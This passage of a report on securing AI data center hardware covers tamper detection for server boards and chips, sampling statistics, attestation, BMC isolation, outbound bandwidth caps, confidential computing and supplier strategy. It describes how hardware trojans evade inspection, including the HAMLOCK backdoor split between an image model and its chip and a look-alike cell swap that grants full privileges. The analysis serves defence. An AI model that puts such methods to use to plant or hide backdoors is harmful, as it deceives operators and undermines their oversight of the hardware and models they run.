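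| Destructive teardown | Altered circuits inside a chip | Days to weeks per chip, and the chip itself | Changes that look identical under the microscope |

None of the four methods is a good way to find altered firmware, because a memory chip looks the same whatever it holds. To check the firmware, a technician can clip a reader onto the chip that stores the BMC's firmware, copy the contents and compare them with the vendor's release. The equipment is cheap, and the check does not destroy the server.

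Factories already photograph boards automatically to find assembly faults. A large buyer can ask for those images and compare them with the boards it receives, although a dishonest factory could send pictures of a board that has not been tampered with.

X-rays show the inner layers of a circuit board without damaging it. According to *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023), they can reveal missing or misaligned components, and traces that are joined, broken or uneven. Looking inside a chip is much harder. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that laboratory X-ray methods that work without a vacuum resolve details of 300 to 600 nanometers, which is far too coarse to show a modern transistor. Finer scans are possible, but one made with an older detector took about 240 hours to cover one region of one sample. Chip factories use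 such scans to investigate faults and want results in about a day.

Thummala and colleagues propose a test that is cheaper than a teardown but more thorough than a basic check. They record the power that a small microcontroller uses while it runs a fixed task, and train an AI model on recordings from genuine devices only. The model flags devices whose power use looks unusual. Their work is a proof of concept on a simple chip. A BMC runs a full operating system with many tasks at once, so its normal power use would probably vary more and make small changes harder to detect.

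### Two experiments on altered boards

Nearly every added chip needs power and usually takes it from the board. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) uses this to detect extra or different parts. With the board switched off, the test sends signals of many frequencies into the power wiring and measures the impedance, which is how strongly the wiring resists each frequency. An extra or different part changes the measured impedance. The probes cost about $20 each, but the analyzer that produces the signals costs far more.

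They tried the method on several kinds of board:

| Boards | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 genuine and 5 altered Arduino Due boards | No errors with three or five measuring points |
| 3 genuine and 3 counterfeit Intel network cards | No errors |
| 7 new MSI motherboards from two production lines | No errors in telling the lines apart |
| 5 PYNQ-Z2 boards, 2 of them with a recycled main chip | Errors with a single cutoff |
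| 39 Arduino Uno boards and copies from three vendors | No errors in telling official boards from the others |

On the Arduino Due boards, measuring at one point gave the right answer between 62% and 91% of the time, depending on where the point was, while measuring at any four points gave no errors.

These results are encouraging, but the samples were very small. A test that catches only 55% of altered boards would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty, so the Arduino Due result does not show that the method rarely misses an altered board. None of the boards tested was a server board. The closest was the MSI motherboard, which has six layers and hundreds of components.

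Zhu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the test and hides a chip next to capacitors, which smooth the power supply and mask the chip's effect. Measuring at a single point away from the chip was 52% accurate at best, about the same as guessing. Measuring between two points on either side of the chip worked much better, but doubling the number of capacitors reduced accuracy again. An AI server board has many capacitors, so a tester would need many measuring points and should expect worse results than on an Arduino.

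The second experiment used a simulation as the reference instead of a genuine board. In *Parasitic Circus*, Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) calculated a board's expected electrical curve from its design files and compared it with measurements. They used six versions of one board design, from a bare board to one with nine capacitors, with the added capacitors standing in for tampering. The matching version scored closest to each of the six simulated references.

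Some margins were tiny. Against the three-capacitor reference, the correct version scored 30 and the version with one capacitor missing scored 33, where a lower score means a closer match. This was a hard case because the missing capacitor belonged to a different power supply from the one measured. If a tester used one cutoff for all six references, set high enough to accept every correct version, 3 of the 30 mismatched combinations would also pass, a miss rate of 10%. Separate cutoffs would catch all 30 on these numbers, but a gap of three points leaves little room for ordinary differences between copies of a board.

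The simulation also needs good estimates of small electrical effects in each component, which even the component's maker may not know exactly. A hyperscaler that designs its own boards could try this method, but a buyer of an ODM's standard server would first have to get the design files.

### When the reference is wrong

Visual, X-ray and electrical tests usually compare a delivered board with a reference sample that the tester believes is unaltered. If the factory put the same implant on every board, the reference has it too, and the comparison shows no difference. Saadat Safa and colleagues point out that only a trustworthy factory can make a genuine reference, and a buyer who had such a factory would have less need for the test.

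The buyer can partly work around this by taking one board apart completely and, if it is clean, using its measurements as the reference for the rest. It can also compare boards from two factories, or keep a board from the first prototype run, made before an attacker had much reason to be interested. To spoil these comparisons, an attacker would have had to tamper with boards at both factories, or with the prototypes.

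Legitimate manufacturing changes can cause false alarms. The two MSI production lines differed because one used another model of a single transistor, and the test flagged this legitimate change as it would a counterfeit. Some genuine PYNQ-Z2 boards with chips made in different weeks differed more from each other than a genuine board did from one with a recycled chip. Zhu and colleagues also found two batches among one vendor's Arduino copies that they could not tell apart by eye.

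When an ODM substitutes parts during a shortage, tests that compare servers with a reference will flag servers that have not been tampered with. An ODM with two approved choices for each of five parts can build 32 versions of the same board. If the hardware bill of materials names the substitutes, the tester can collect references for the versions that arrive. But an attacker who knows the list can disguise an implant as an approved substitute, so the buyer should also open a few of the substitutes.

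### Taking chips apart

A laboratory checks the circuits inside a chip by grinding or etching it down and photographing the layers with an electron microscope. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a 2023 test of how well this works. The researchers had four chips, with smallest features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers, and the design files for each. They could not alter finished chips, so they altered the design files and had colleagues look for the differences without knowing where they were.

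The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometer chip, where one speck of dust can cover a whole row of circuits. The method also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small circuits that carry out logical operations. That is only about one per 3,000 cells, but a person has to check each alarm, and an AI accelerator has far more cells than these chips.

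*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) reanalyzed the same images with an improved method that found every change in the original test. The team behind that test had hoped that better microscopes and cleaner rooms would solve the problem at 28 nanometers, but the paper identified a harder one. Each of the four chips used some cells that do different jobs but look the same, or nearly the same, in the images. Most of these pairs are opposites, with one cell outputting a 1 where the other outputs a 0. On the 28-nanometer chip, the improved method could not separate five pairs at all.

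They then showed that an attacker could give every program the highest level of access on a small open-source processor by swapping two such cells in its design. They tested the change in simulation and did not manufacture the chip. Some more expensive imaging techniques might distinguish the cells, and chip designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the look-alike cells.

The buyer of an AI accelerator is in a worse position than either team, because current accelerators have features much smaller than 28 nanometers and the chip's designer does not normally give customers the layout to compare against. The work is also slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests speeding it up by grinding several copies of a chip down to different layers at once, which could use up 100 copies of a chip with 100 layers. Examining only one important area, such as the part that holds the security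 keys, would be cheaper.

A clean result also applies only to the moment of the test. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes this as a gap between "time of check" and "time of use", because someone can swap or alter a chip after the inspection. A server that spends a month in a warehouse after its inspection is exposed to the same risk.

### How many machines to test

Suppose a buyer tests a random fraction *f* of its machines, and *k* of all the machines are altered. Each altered machine escapes testing with a probability of 1 − *f*. All *k* escape with a probability of about (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of testing at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If the test detects only a share *s* of the alterations in the machines tested, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 1 − (1 − *sf*)^*k*.

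For a delivery of 10,000 servers, this gives:

| Altered servers | Servers tested | Chance of a discovery, perfect test | Chance if the test catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 95% | 91% |
| 10 | 300 | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 2,600 | 95% | 90% |
| 1 | 300 | 3% | 2% |

Testing 300 servers works well for detecting whether someone has altered one in a hundred, but poorly when only ten servers have been altered, and it is nearly useless when only one has. Replacing a perfect test with one that catches 80% of the altered servers tested lowers the chance of detection in the second row by only four percentage points, because most of the altered servers were never in the sample.

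If each test destroyed a whole server, at about $170,000 per server, 300 tests would cost about $51 million and 2,600 about $440 million. A laboratory would usually destroy only one board or a few chips, but these figures illustrate why buyers reserve teardowns for very small samples.

A weak test run on every server can be more likely to find tampering than an excellent test run on a few. Suppose a quick electrical check catches only one alteration in five. Run on all 10,000 servers, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one of ten altered machines, compared with 26% for a perfect test on 300. The 89% figure assumes that the check has a separate, independent chance of catching each altered server. If all ten carry the same implant and the check cannot detect it, testing more servers will not help.

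The weak test also needs a low false-alarm rate. At 1%, it would flag about 100 unaltered servers out of 10,000, along with perhaps two of the ten altered ones. All of the flagged servers would need closer examination, but that is still much less work than tearing down 2,600.

The buyer itself has to choose the sample, after delivery, and keep the choice from the supplier. If the factory knows which servers the buyer will inspect, it can make sure those are clean. The buyer also has to sample replacement boards.

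Even a 26% chance of discovery may be too high for the attacker, because one discovery would alert every other customer. Sampling may therefore deter some attacks that it would probably not have caught, though nobody outside those services can say how many.

### How a server identifies itself

Attestation lets the buyer check every machine's firmware. The process has five steps, of which the last covers the parts on the board:

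1. **Identity.** The chip's maker gives each chip a private key that stays inside it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate links the key to that maker.
2. **Measurement.** The chip stores a hash of each piece of firmware where later software cannot change it.
3. **Signed report.** The buyer's computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the stored hashes. An attacker cannot simply replay an old, clean report, because it would contain the wrong number.
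4. **Comparison.** The buyer's computer checks the signature, the certificate and the hashes.
5. **Parts list.** At the factory, the manufacturer records the server's components and their serial numbers in a signed file called a platform certificate. When the server arrives, a program lists the components it can find and compares them with the file.

NIST's Special Publication 1800-34, a practical guide from 2022, shows how to put these steps together. NIST built working examples with companies including Dell, HPE and Intel. In these, the manufacturer creates the record at the factory, the customer checks the machine against it on arrival, and monitoring software keeps checking while the machine is in use. The guide covers ordinary laptops and servers and relies on a security chip, such as a TPM, to tie the record to one machine.

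Dell and HPE offer factory records of this kind for some of their servers. Comparable public offers from ODMs for AI racks are hard to find. A hyperscaler can ask Quanta or Foxconn for such a record and may already have done so privately. A smaller buyer should ask before ordering, because the factory has to make the record before the machine ships.

An AI server holds many components with their own firmware, including GPUs and network cards. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, gives them a common way to report on that firmware, so the server's maker does not need a separate method for each supplier's parts. It comes from DMTF, the industry group behind the Redfish management standard. Usually the BMC or the main processor agrees on a version and a cryptographic method with a component, fetches its certificate, sends it a random number, and requests signed measurements.

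NVIDIA's data center GPUs have used SPDM for attestation since the H100 generation, so owners of current NVIDIA servers can already get signed reports from the most expensive chips in them. Support on the smaller parts varies, and a server advertised as supporting attestation may support it only for the processor and the GPUs. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of every component that stores firmware and find out which ones can answer an SPDM request.

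Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that takes the measurements used in attestation. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project. A chip company builds it into its own processor or accelerator, where it holds the chip's identity and measures the first firmware to run. Because the design is public, more people can check it for mistakes than could check a secret one.

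Caliptra has to be built into the chip, so nobody can add it to servers that are already running. Little public information exists on which AI servers now in use contain it, so a buyer has to ask about each chip. An open design also doesn't prove that the factory built the chip to match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an open root of trust could be a decoy that the rest of the chip does not depend on.

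### What a valid report leaves out

A valid signature proves where firmware came from, not that it is harmless, so a backdoor in the supplier's official release still passes. Attestation should catch cruder changes, but an attacker who replaces the first code to run, which is supposed to measure everything else, can make the replacement report the hashes of a clean system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that checking for this may require taking the chip apart and scanning the memory that holds the code, ideally only for the first stage of start-up.

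The program that checks a server against its platform certificate can list only the components that send it identifying data, so it would miss an added chip like the one Bloomberg alleged. A dishonest factory can also alter the server first and then sign an accurate-looking certificate for it.

Platform certificates are most useful against changes made after the server leaves the factory. That is valuable because the proven cases of altered equipment all happened after the genuine manufacturer had finished. A counterfeit switch would have had no valid certificate, and firmware that the NSA loaded in transit might well have produced the wrong hash. A buyer worried about resellers and freight handlers therefore gets a lot from a fairly cheap check.

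Attestation and board inspection both fail if someone alters a chip's design. Every copy then has the same hidden circuit, so comparing copies does not reveal it. Each chip has the right part number, sits in the right place on the board, and may also hold a genuine key and run genuine firmware.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on AI chips, in which a backdoor is split between an image-recognition model and the chip that runs it. A small change to the model makes a few of its internal values unusually high when a picture contains a secret pattern. A tiny hidden circuit in the chip detects those values and changes the model's answer. On a normal chip, the altered model gives the right answer even when the pattern is there, so people who test only the model find nothing wrong.

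On three standard image datasets, the attack worked every time the pattern appeared, and the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly fell. The hidden circuit increased the chip's area and power use by as little as 0.01%. The researchers conclude that hardware tests could not detect it because normal differences between chips are larger than that. They inferred this from the circuit's size and did not run any tests to measure how often it would be missed.

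The experiment's conditions also differ from those in an AI data center. Amgain and colleagues studied specialized chips for small devices and excluded commercial GPUs. Their attacker has to change the model as well as the chip, which is easy for a manufacturer that receives the customer's model and installs it, but an ODM does not normally get a lab's weights. Still, in data center hardware too, a circuit triggered by a rare signal will stay inactive during any test that does not produce that signal.

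### Whether sampled tests are worth requiring

The draft SL5 standard makes acceptance tests a requirement. Thiergart and colleagues want an AI lab to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery and confirm three things:

- the accelerator can keep the host server out of its protected memory
- it produces valid attestation reports
- it refuses firmware without a proper signature

A separate control is to physically inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical measurement.

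The draft does not say how large the sample should be. If the lab receives 10,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and 100 of those 80,000 accelerators have been altered, testing 300 would give only a 31% chance of including at least one altered accelerator.

Current hardware may also fall short of the draft's conditions. Thiergart and colleagues write that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, whereas they want the accelerator to control both itself. They add that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. A lab testing a Blackwell GPU therefore has to test the server's processor too, and a pass would still not meet the draft's conditions.

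In their Gladstone AI report, Harris and Harris argue against relying on screening at all, saying it cannot stop an attacker who controls much of the supply chain.

Random sampling works best when many machines have been altered, but an attacker with wide enough control to do that can also supply the reference board, the expected hashes and the certificate. The tester could then examine all 10,000 servers, compare each with a doctored reference and pass every one. This objection to testing is therefore strong where the lab gets both the hardware and the means of checking it from the same source, and weaker where the lab has its own design files, firmware builds or reference boards.

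Harris and Harris are also right about altered chip designs. Thiergart and colleagues concede in the SL5 draft that someone who can change a chip during manufacturing could install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. A chip with a dormant circuit like HAMLOCK's could pass all three of their acceptance tests, because those tests only check that the security features work.

The three tests are much better at finding careless engineering than at finding deliberate implants. Manufacturers have shipped servers with open bridges to the BMC and computers with test keys, and a lab that tries to load unsigned firmware will quickly find out whether someone forgot to turn on the signature check. Such a mistake usually affects a whole model or firmware version, so a few tests should find it. These mistakes are far better documented than implants, so the SL5 tests would be worth their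 cost even if they never found an implant.

Screening also makes tampering harder for attackers who control only one warehouse or production line, which is probably most of them. The SL5 draft is right to require tests, but passing them doesn't prove that a lab's hardware is clean. Labs should go further than the draft by collecting attestation reports from every accelerator, since software can do that automatically. They should use sampling only for tests that need a technician or a microscope.

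## Limiting the harm when a supplier is compromised

A buyer that questions its suppliers and tests what they deliver can still end up with some altered or badly built servers. Operators can arrange their networks, firmware and purchases to limit the damage one bad server can do. Most of these measures work equally well against planted and careless flaws, so the operator does not have to find out which kind it has.

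### Isolating the management network

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has wide powers over its server, so operators should close off the management network first. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating this network as "Tier-0", a label for systems that let an intruder who controls them control everything else. It advises operators to isolate the network, harden the routes to the BMCs and monitor them where possible.

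An operator can put the BMCs on separate switches with no route to the internet, make administrators log in through one well-guarded computer, and block the BMCs from contacting each other. The last step is especially useful against a bad supplier, because on an open management network, one malicious BMC in a delivery of 10,000 servers can attack the other 9,999.

Isolation keeps outsiders from using a default password or a login flaw like the one in MegaRAC. It also blocks one route IAPS lists for stealing model weights, sending them out through the management network. But the BMC still controls its own server, so instructions loaded before delivery could make it sabotage a training run. On some servers, it can also send data through the main network port unless the operator turns that option off. Isolation also doesn't stop an intruder who already controls the server's operating system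 from reaching the BMC from inside, as Pantsdown allowed.

Harris and Harris suggest testing security designs on as few as eight GPUs with a simulated network before building at full scale. In such a setup, an operator could give testers full control of one BMC and see what else they can reach.

### Restricting outbound traffic

Servers in a training cluster exchange so much data that inspecting it all is impractical. Much less data needs to leave the cluster, so the exit is a better place to control data flow. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the model weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated area within a network that has no outside connections. Hardware at the enclave's boundary would cap how fast data can leave.

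The bandwidth cap works because frontier models are about a terabyte or more. At 1 megabit per second, copying 1 terabyte takes about 93 days. The same connection can carry roughly 30,000 tokens per second, at four bytes each, which is plenty for many research tasks. However, an attacker could shrink the weights first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the 93 days to 23, and the slightly worse model might still be good enough. The operator should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy worth stealing.

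A cap on outbound traffic limits bulk theft even if the attacker controls every server in the enclave and nobody notices. It does not stop the theft of small secrets, such as an encryption key or a research idea, which can be sent in seconds even under the cap. It also does not prevent sabotage, which needs no outbound traffic. Someone could bypass the cap by physically removing a storage drive, or the compromised supplier could be the company that made the rate limiter.

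The cap is much harder to apply to a public product. A lab serving a million users at once, at 50 tokens per second each, sends out about 1.6 gigabits per second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in under an hour and a half. Thiergart and colleagues instead have in mind a lab that uses its best models mainly to automate its own research. Even for such a lab, larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which the SL5 draft concedes might make training across several sites infeasible.

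### Replacing the manufacturer's firmware

An operator with the source code and the necessary keys can replace the ODM's BMC firmware with its own build. This removes the ODM's default passwords and any backdoor in the replaced code, and the operator no longer has to wait for the ODM to release fixes. But the operator is then responsible for any bugs in its own build, and OpenBMC has had critical flaws. Replacing the BMC firmware also doesn't change the hardware or the firmware in other components.

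The accelerator is the most important of those components, and the operator usually has no choice about it. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the chip company. The accelerator would then reject firmware that an ODM had altered, but the lab would still have to trust the chip company.

The largest cloud companies go further and add security chips of their own design:

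- **Google** described its Titan chip in 2017. Titan checks the server's boot firmware and can keep the rest of the machine from starting until the check succeeds.
- **Amazon** built its Nitro System around separate cards that handle networking, storage and management. A security chip on the motherboard keeps the main processor from changing firmware. Amazon says its own staff have no way to log in to a Nitro server.
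- **Microsoft** developed Project Cerberus, a security chip that checks the firmware of the motherboard and attached components, and shared the design through the Open Compute Project.

These chips are a strong defense against firmware altered at the factory or in transit, because the cloud company decides which firmware the server may run. Like attestation, they don't detect undeclared components or backdoors in approved firmware. The ODM usually solders the chip onto the board, so a dishonest ODM could try to route signals around it. The companies have described how the designs should work, but outsiders have little information about how often the chips have stopped a real attack.

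Few smaller AI cloud companies could justify designing a chip, but they could put the management and security parts on a replaceable module, as Cloudflare does. Cloudflare's module runs OpenBMC and connects to the main board through a standard interface. Cloudflare can upgrade the module without redesigning the board, or reuse it in the next generation of servers. A buyer could also order the module and the main board from different companies, so that the board's maker does not supply the part that checks it. Harris and Harris note that the BMC is modular in newer Blackwell systems, which may make this easier for AI servers.

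A buyer without firmware engineers can pay someone else to do the work. Oxide sells complete racks with a hardware root of trust and open-source firmware. It markets them against conventional on-premises equipment rather than GPU clusters, so an AI company would have to check that they suit its needs. NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's networking and security, includes ASTRA, which StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes as a single control point for setting up and isolating large AI systems. ASTRA could give a small cloud company some of what Amazon gets from Nitro, but the company would rely on NVIDIA's design instead of its own and would have a single control point that is attractive to attackers.

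### Protecting weights from a compromised server

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Under their design, running a model would go roughly like this:

1. The accelerator uses attestation to prove its identity and firmware version to the holder of the model's decryption key.
2. The key holder sends the key so that only this accelerator can read it.
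3. The accelerator blocks the server from the relevant part of its memory and then decrypts the weights.
4. It runs only signed code and encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators.
5. It encrypts the results before letting the server read that memory again.

A malicious BMC, main processor or added chip on the server's board would have access only to encrypted data. It could still stop the work by cutting the power or blocking data. A flaw inside the accelerator would still be dangerous.

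Signed code alone does not prevent every attack. A compromised server can still run several approved operations, each harmless by itself, in an order that leaks data. The SL5 draft calls this a composition attack. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator's firmware checks the order of operations to prevent this. Alternatively, labs could combine the operations into larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data separately or together. They could do this without the chip company's help, but it would make their software more complicated.

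NVIDIA's current protection depends on the server's main processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms that both generations need a processor with its own protected environment, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The processor sets up a virtual machine whose memory the server's other software cannot read. NVIDIA's driver runs inside it and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. The protection therefore fails if an attacker breaks the processor's part of it, which is why Blackwell falls short of the draft's aim.

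The shortfall matters less to a buyer who is mainly worried about an ODM, because Intel or AMD designs the processor. In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks the BMC from customers' data, gives it only basic health information, and turns off JTAG, the debugging connection. A malicious BMC would therefore have a hard time reading weights from the GPU.

Physical attacks are a bigger concern. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic ones in the threat model, such as a device that intercepts data between the processor and the GPU, and exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks". Thiergart and colleagues therefore overstate the gap when they write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The narrower exclusion still matters for supply-chain security, because a factory has more time and better tools for a sophisticated attack than an intruder in a data center. NVIDIA also excludes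 denial of service, so a hidden off switch would still work.

Newer chips improve on this, but probably do not meet the SL5 aim. On Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, NVIDIA extends the protected environment across the CPUs, all 72 GPUs and the links between them. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell's encrypts it. Vera Rubin also supports attestation without an outside connection, which an isolated lab would need. However, NVIDIA describes the CPU and GPU as sharing one trust domain, so the GPU does not appear to protect itself independently of the CPU. Because NVIDIA designs both chips, the buyer has fewer companies to trust, but one company's mistake could undermine both.

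Buyers of Grace Blackwell racks, such as the GB200, should ask whether their exact model supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's comparison table lists the feature as unavailable on the Grace processor and supported on its successor, Vera. According to a reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, NVIDIA fixed Grace's design before Arm had finished its standard for the feature. But a reply in another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, describes the missing support as specific to the GB10, a smaller Grace Blackwell chip. The replies are hard to reconcile, and neither is a good basis for buying a rack. NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 systems do support the feature with suitable Intel or AMD processors.

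Outside researchers also have trouble checking NVIDIA's system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to piece together how it worked before testing whether data stayed protected between the processor and the GPU. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

Turning the protection on slows the system somewhat. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that in tests of one large language model on an HGX B300, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. For a fleet of 10,000 servers, that is like losing 100 to 750 of them, or about $17 million to $128 million of hardware at the recent average price. The tests covered running a finished model, so the slowdown for training could be different.

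Most operators will also have to rely on older chips for some time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* put the new systems at about 20% of NVIDIA's data center revenue that quarter. Features that no current chip has will take even longer to arrive, because chip companies must decide on them before they finish a design. Thiergart and colleagues advise labs to request features at that early stage, but a small cloud company is unlikely to have much influence over NVIDIA's plans.

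### Using more than one supplier

The benefit of a second supplier depends on how the buyer arranges the equipment. Dividing a fleet between two ODMs makes it less likely that every server is compromised, but more likely that some are. Putting two suppliers' products in series makes theft less likely. Thiergart and colleagues require connections between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that if one device leaks its keys, the other's encryption still protects the data.

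Suppose traffic passes through two devices, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that an attacker can read the traffic falls from 5% with one device to 0.25% with two, because both would have to be compromised. The chance that an attacker can cut the connection rises to almost 10%, because compromising either device is enough. A lab that mainly fears theft should accept this trade-off, but one that cannot tolerate interruptions also needs a spare route.

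Buyers can't put servers in series this way, so they have to choose between more suppliers and deeper checks. Suppose a lab has 12 weeks of expert review available. It could spend all 12 on one ODM and reduce the chance of an undetected compromise to 2%, or spend four weeks on each of three ODMs and leave each with a 5% chance. With three ODMs, these assumed percentages give about a 14% chance that at least one is compromised and about a 0.01% chance that all three are.

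A lab that mainly fears theft of its model weights should favor one carefully vetted ODM over several, because a single compromised server could leak the weights and each added supplier is another possible source of one. This reasoning doesn't apply if limits on outbound traffic and accelerator encryption prevent such a leak.

More suppliers also mean more firmware versions to test, more spare parts and more chances to configure something wrongly. NIST warns about such mistakes in its explanation of the diversity control. An operator can reduce the work by running the same OpenBMC build on every ODM's servers, but then one bug affects them all. Harris and Harris want diversity "including at the firmware level", which would avoid this problem but require the operator to maintain several kinds of firmware. A small company is probably safer with one firmware build that its engineers understand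 than with several that they don't.

### Moving production

Harris and Harris want as much production as possible in the United States, including transformers, power supplies, cables, and networking and cooling equipment. Government purchase guarantees would create demand for their proposed alternative to ASPEED's BMC chips. IAPS would first have governments map which data center components come from China, then move those supply chains to "more trusted locations". It suggests that the US Commerce Department discourage Chinese sourcing through its technology import rules and conditions on export permits.

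Like IAPS, Harris and Harris discuss moving supply chains to allied countries, and both groups consider Chinese components the most urgent problem. They differ mainly on whether an allied country's factory is good enough. US production gives the American government more control over the site and protects deliveries if a conflict cuts off Taiwan. Production in allied countries leaves more suppliers to choose from and can use existing factories. IAPS's plan to map the dependencies first is sensible, because moving a cable factory would be a poor use of money if the firmware contractor is the real danger. But Harris and Harris expect relocation to take years, so governments should not wait for a complete map before acting on the parts they already know are critical.

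ODMs are already moving. Wiwynn is investing in the United States and Malaysia, and Foxconn builds servers in Wisconsin. If they keep the same designs, firmware and sub-tier suppliers, a new location solves only some of the problems:

| Problem | Effect of moving final assembly from China to the United States |
|---|---|
| The Chinese government pressures factory staff | Much harder, though it can still recruit people abroad |
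| Someone alters servers in transit | Fewer opportunities on the way to US buyers, but parts still travel |
| A sub-tier supplier alters a component | No change |
| The firmware has a default password or an old flaw | No change |
| Hackers steal designs or signing keys | Little change, as the attack on Foxconn's Wisconsin site suggests |

Relocating production protects better against shortages than against bad firmware. Harris and Harris expect China to favor its own AI projects and quietly delay exports of generators, transformers and other equipment that American data centers need. A factory elsewhere would reduce the risk of such delays even if its products were no more secure. OpenAI's *Strengthening the US AI supply chain* invites proposals for American manufacturing of data center equipment, among other products, and likewise emphasizes shorter timelines and resilience.

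Replacing imports with domestic production too quickly could cause the shortages it is meant to prevent. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, reports that the United States imported $653 billion of data center equipment in 2025, including nearly $580 billion of computing hardware. Large power transformers can take up to five years to arrive, and about 40% of planned US data center capacity faces delays linked to equipment and power. The coalition campaigns for domestic manufacturing, so it has a reason to emphasize dependence on imports, but its figures also show how much production American factories would have to replace.

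Moving only final assembly to the United States should add fairly little to the price of a server, because chips account for most of the cost. If we assume that assembly makes up 5% of the cost of a $170,200 server and would cost twice as much in the United States, the price rises by about $8,500, or $85 million for 10,000 servers. Making the chips, boards and other parts there as well would cost far more, but it is the only form of relocation that deals with a compromised sub-tier supplier.

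Strict rules on location can also reduce the number of suppliers. If the government required American BMC chips and only one company made them, buyers would depend on a newer and less tested supplier instead of ASPEED. Harris and Harris want the replacement to be simple and easy to audit, which would help, but buyers would still need a second source before they could safely drop ASPEED.
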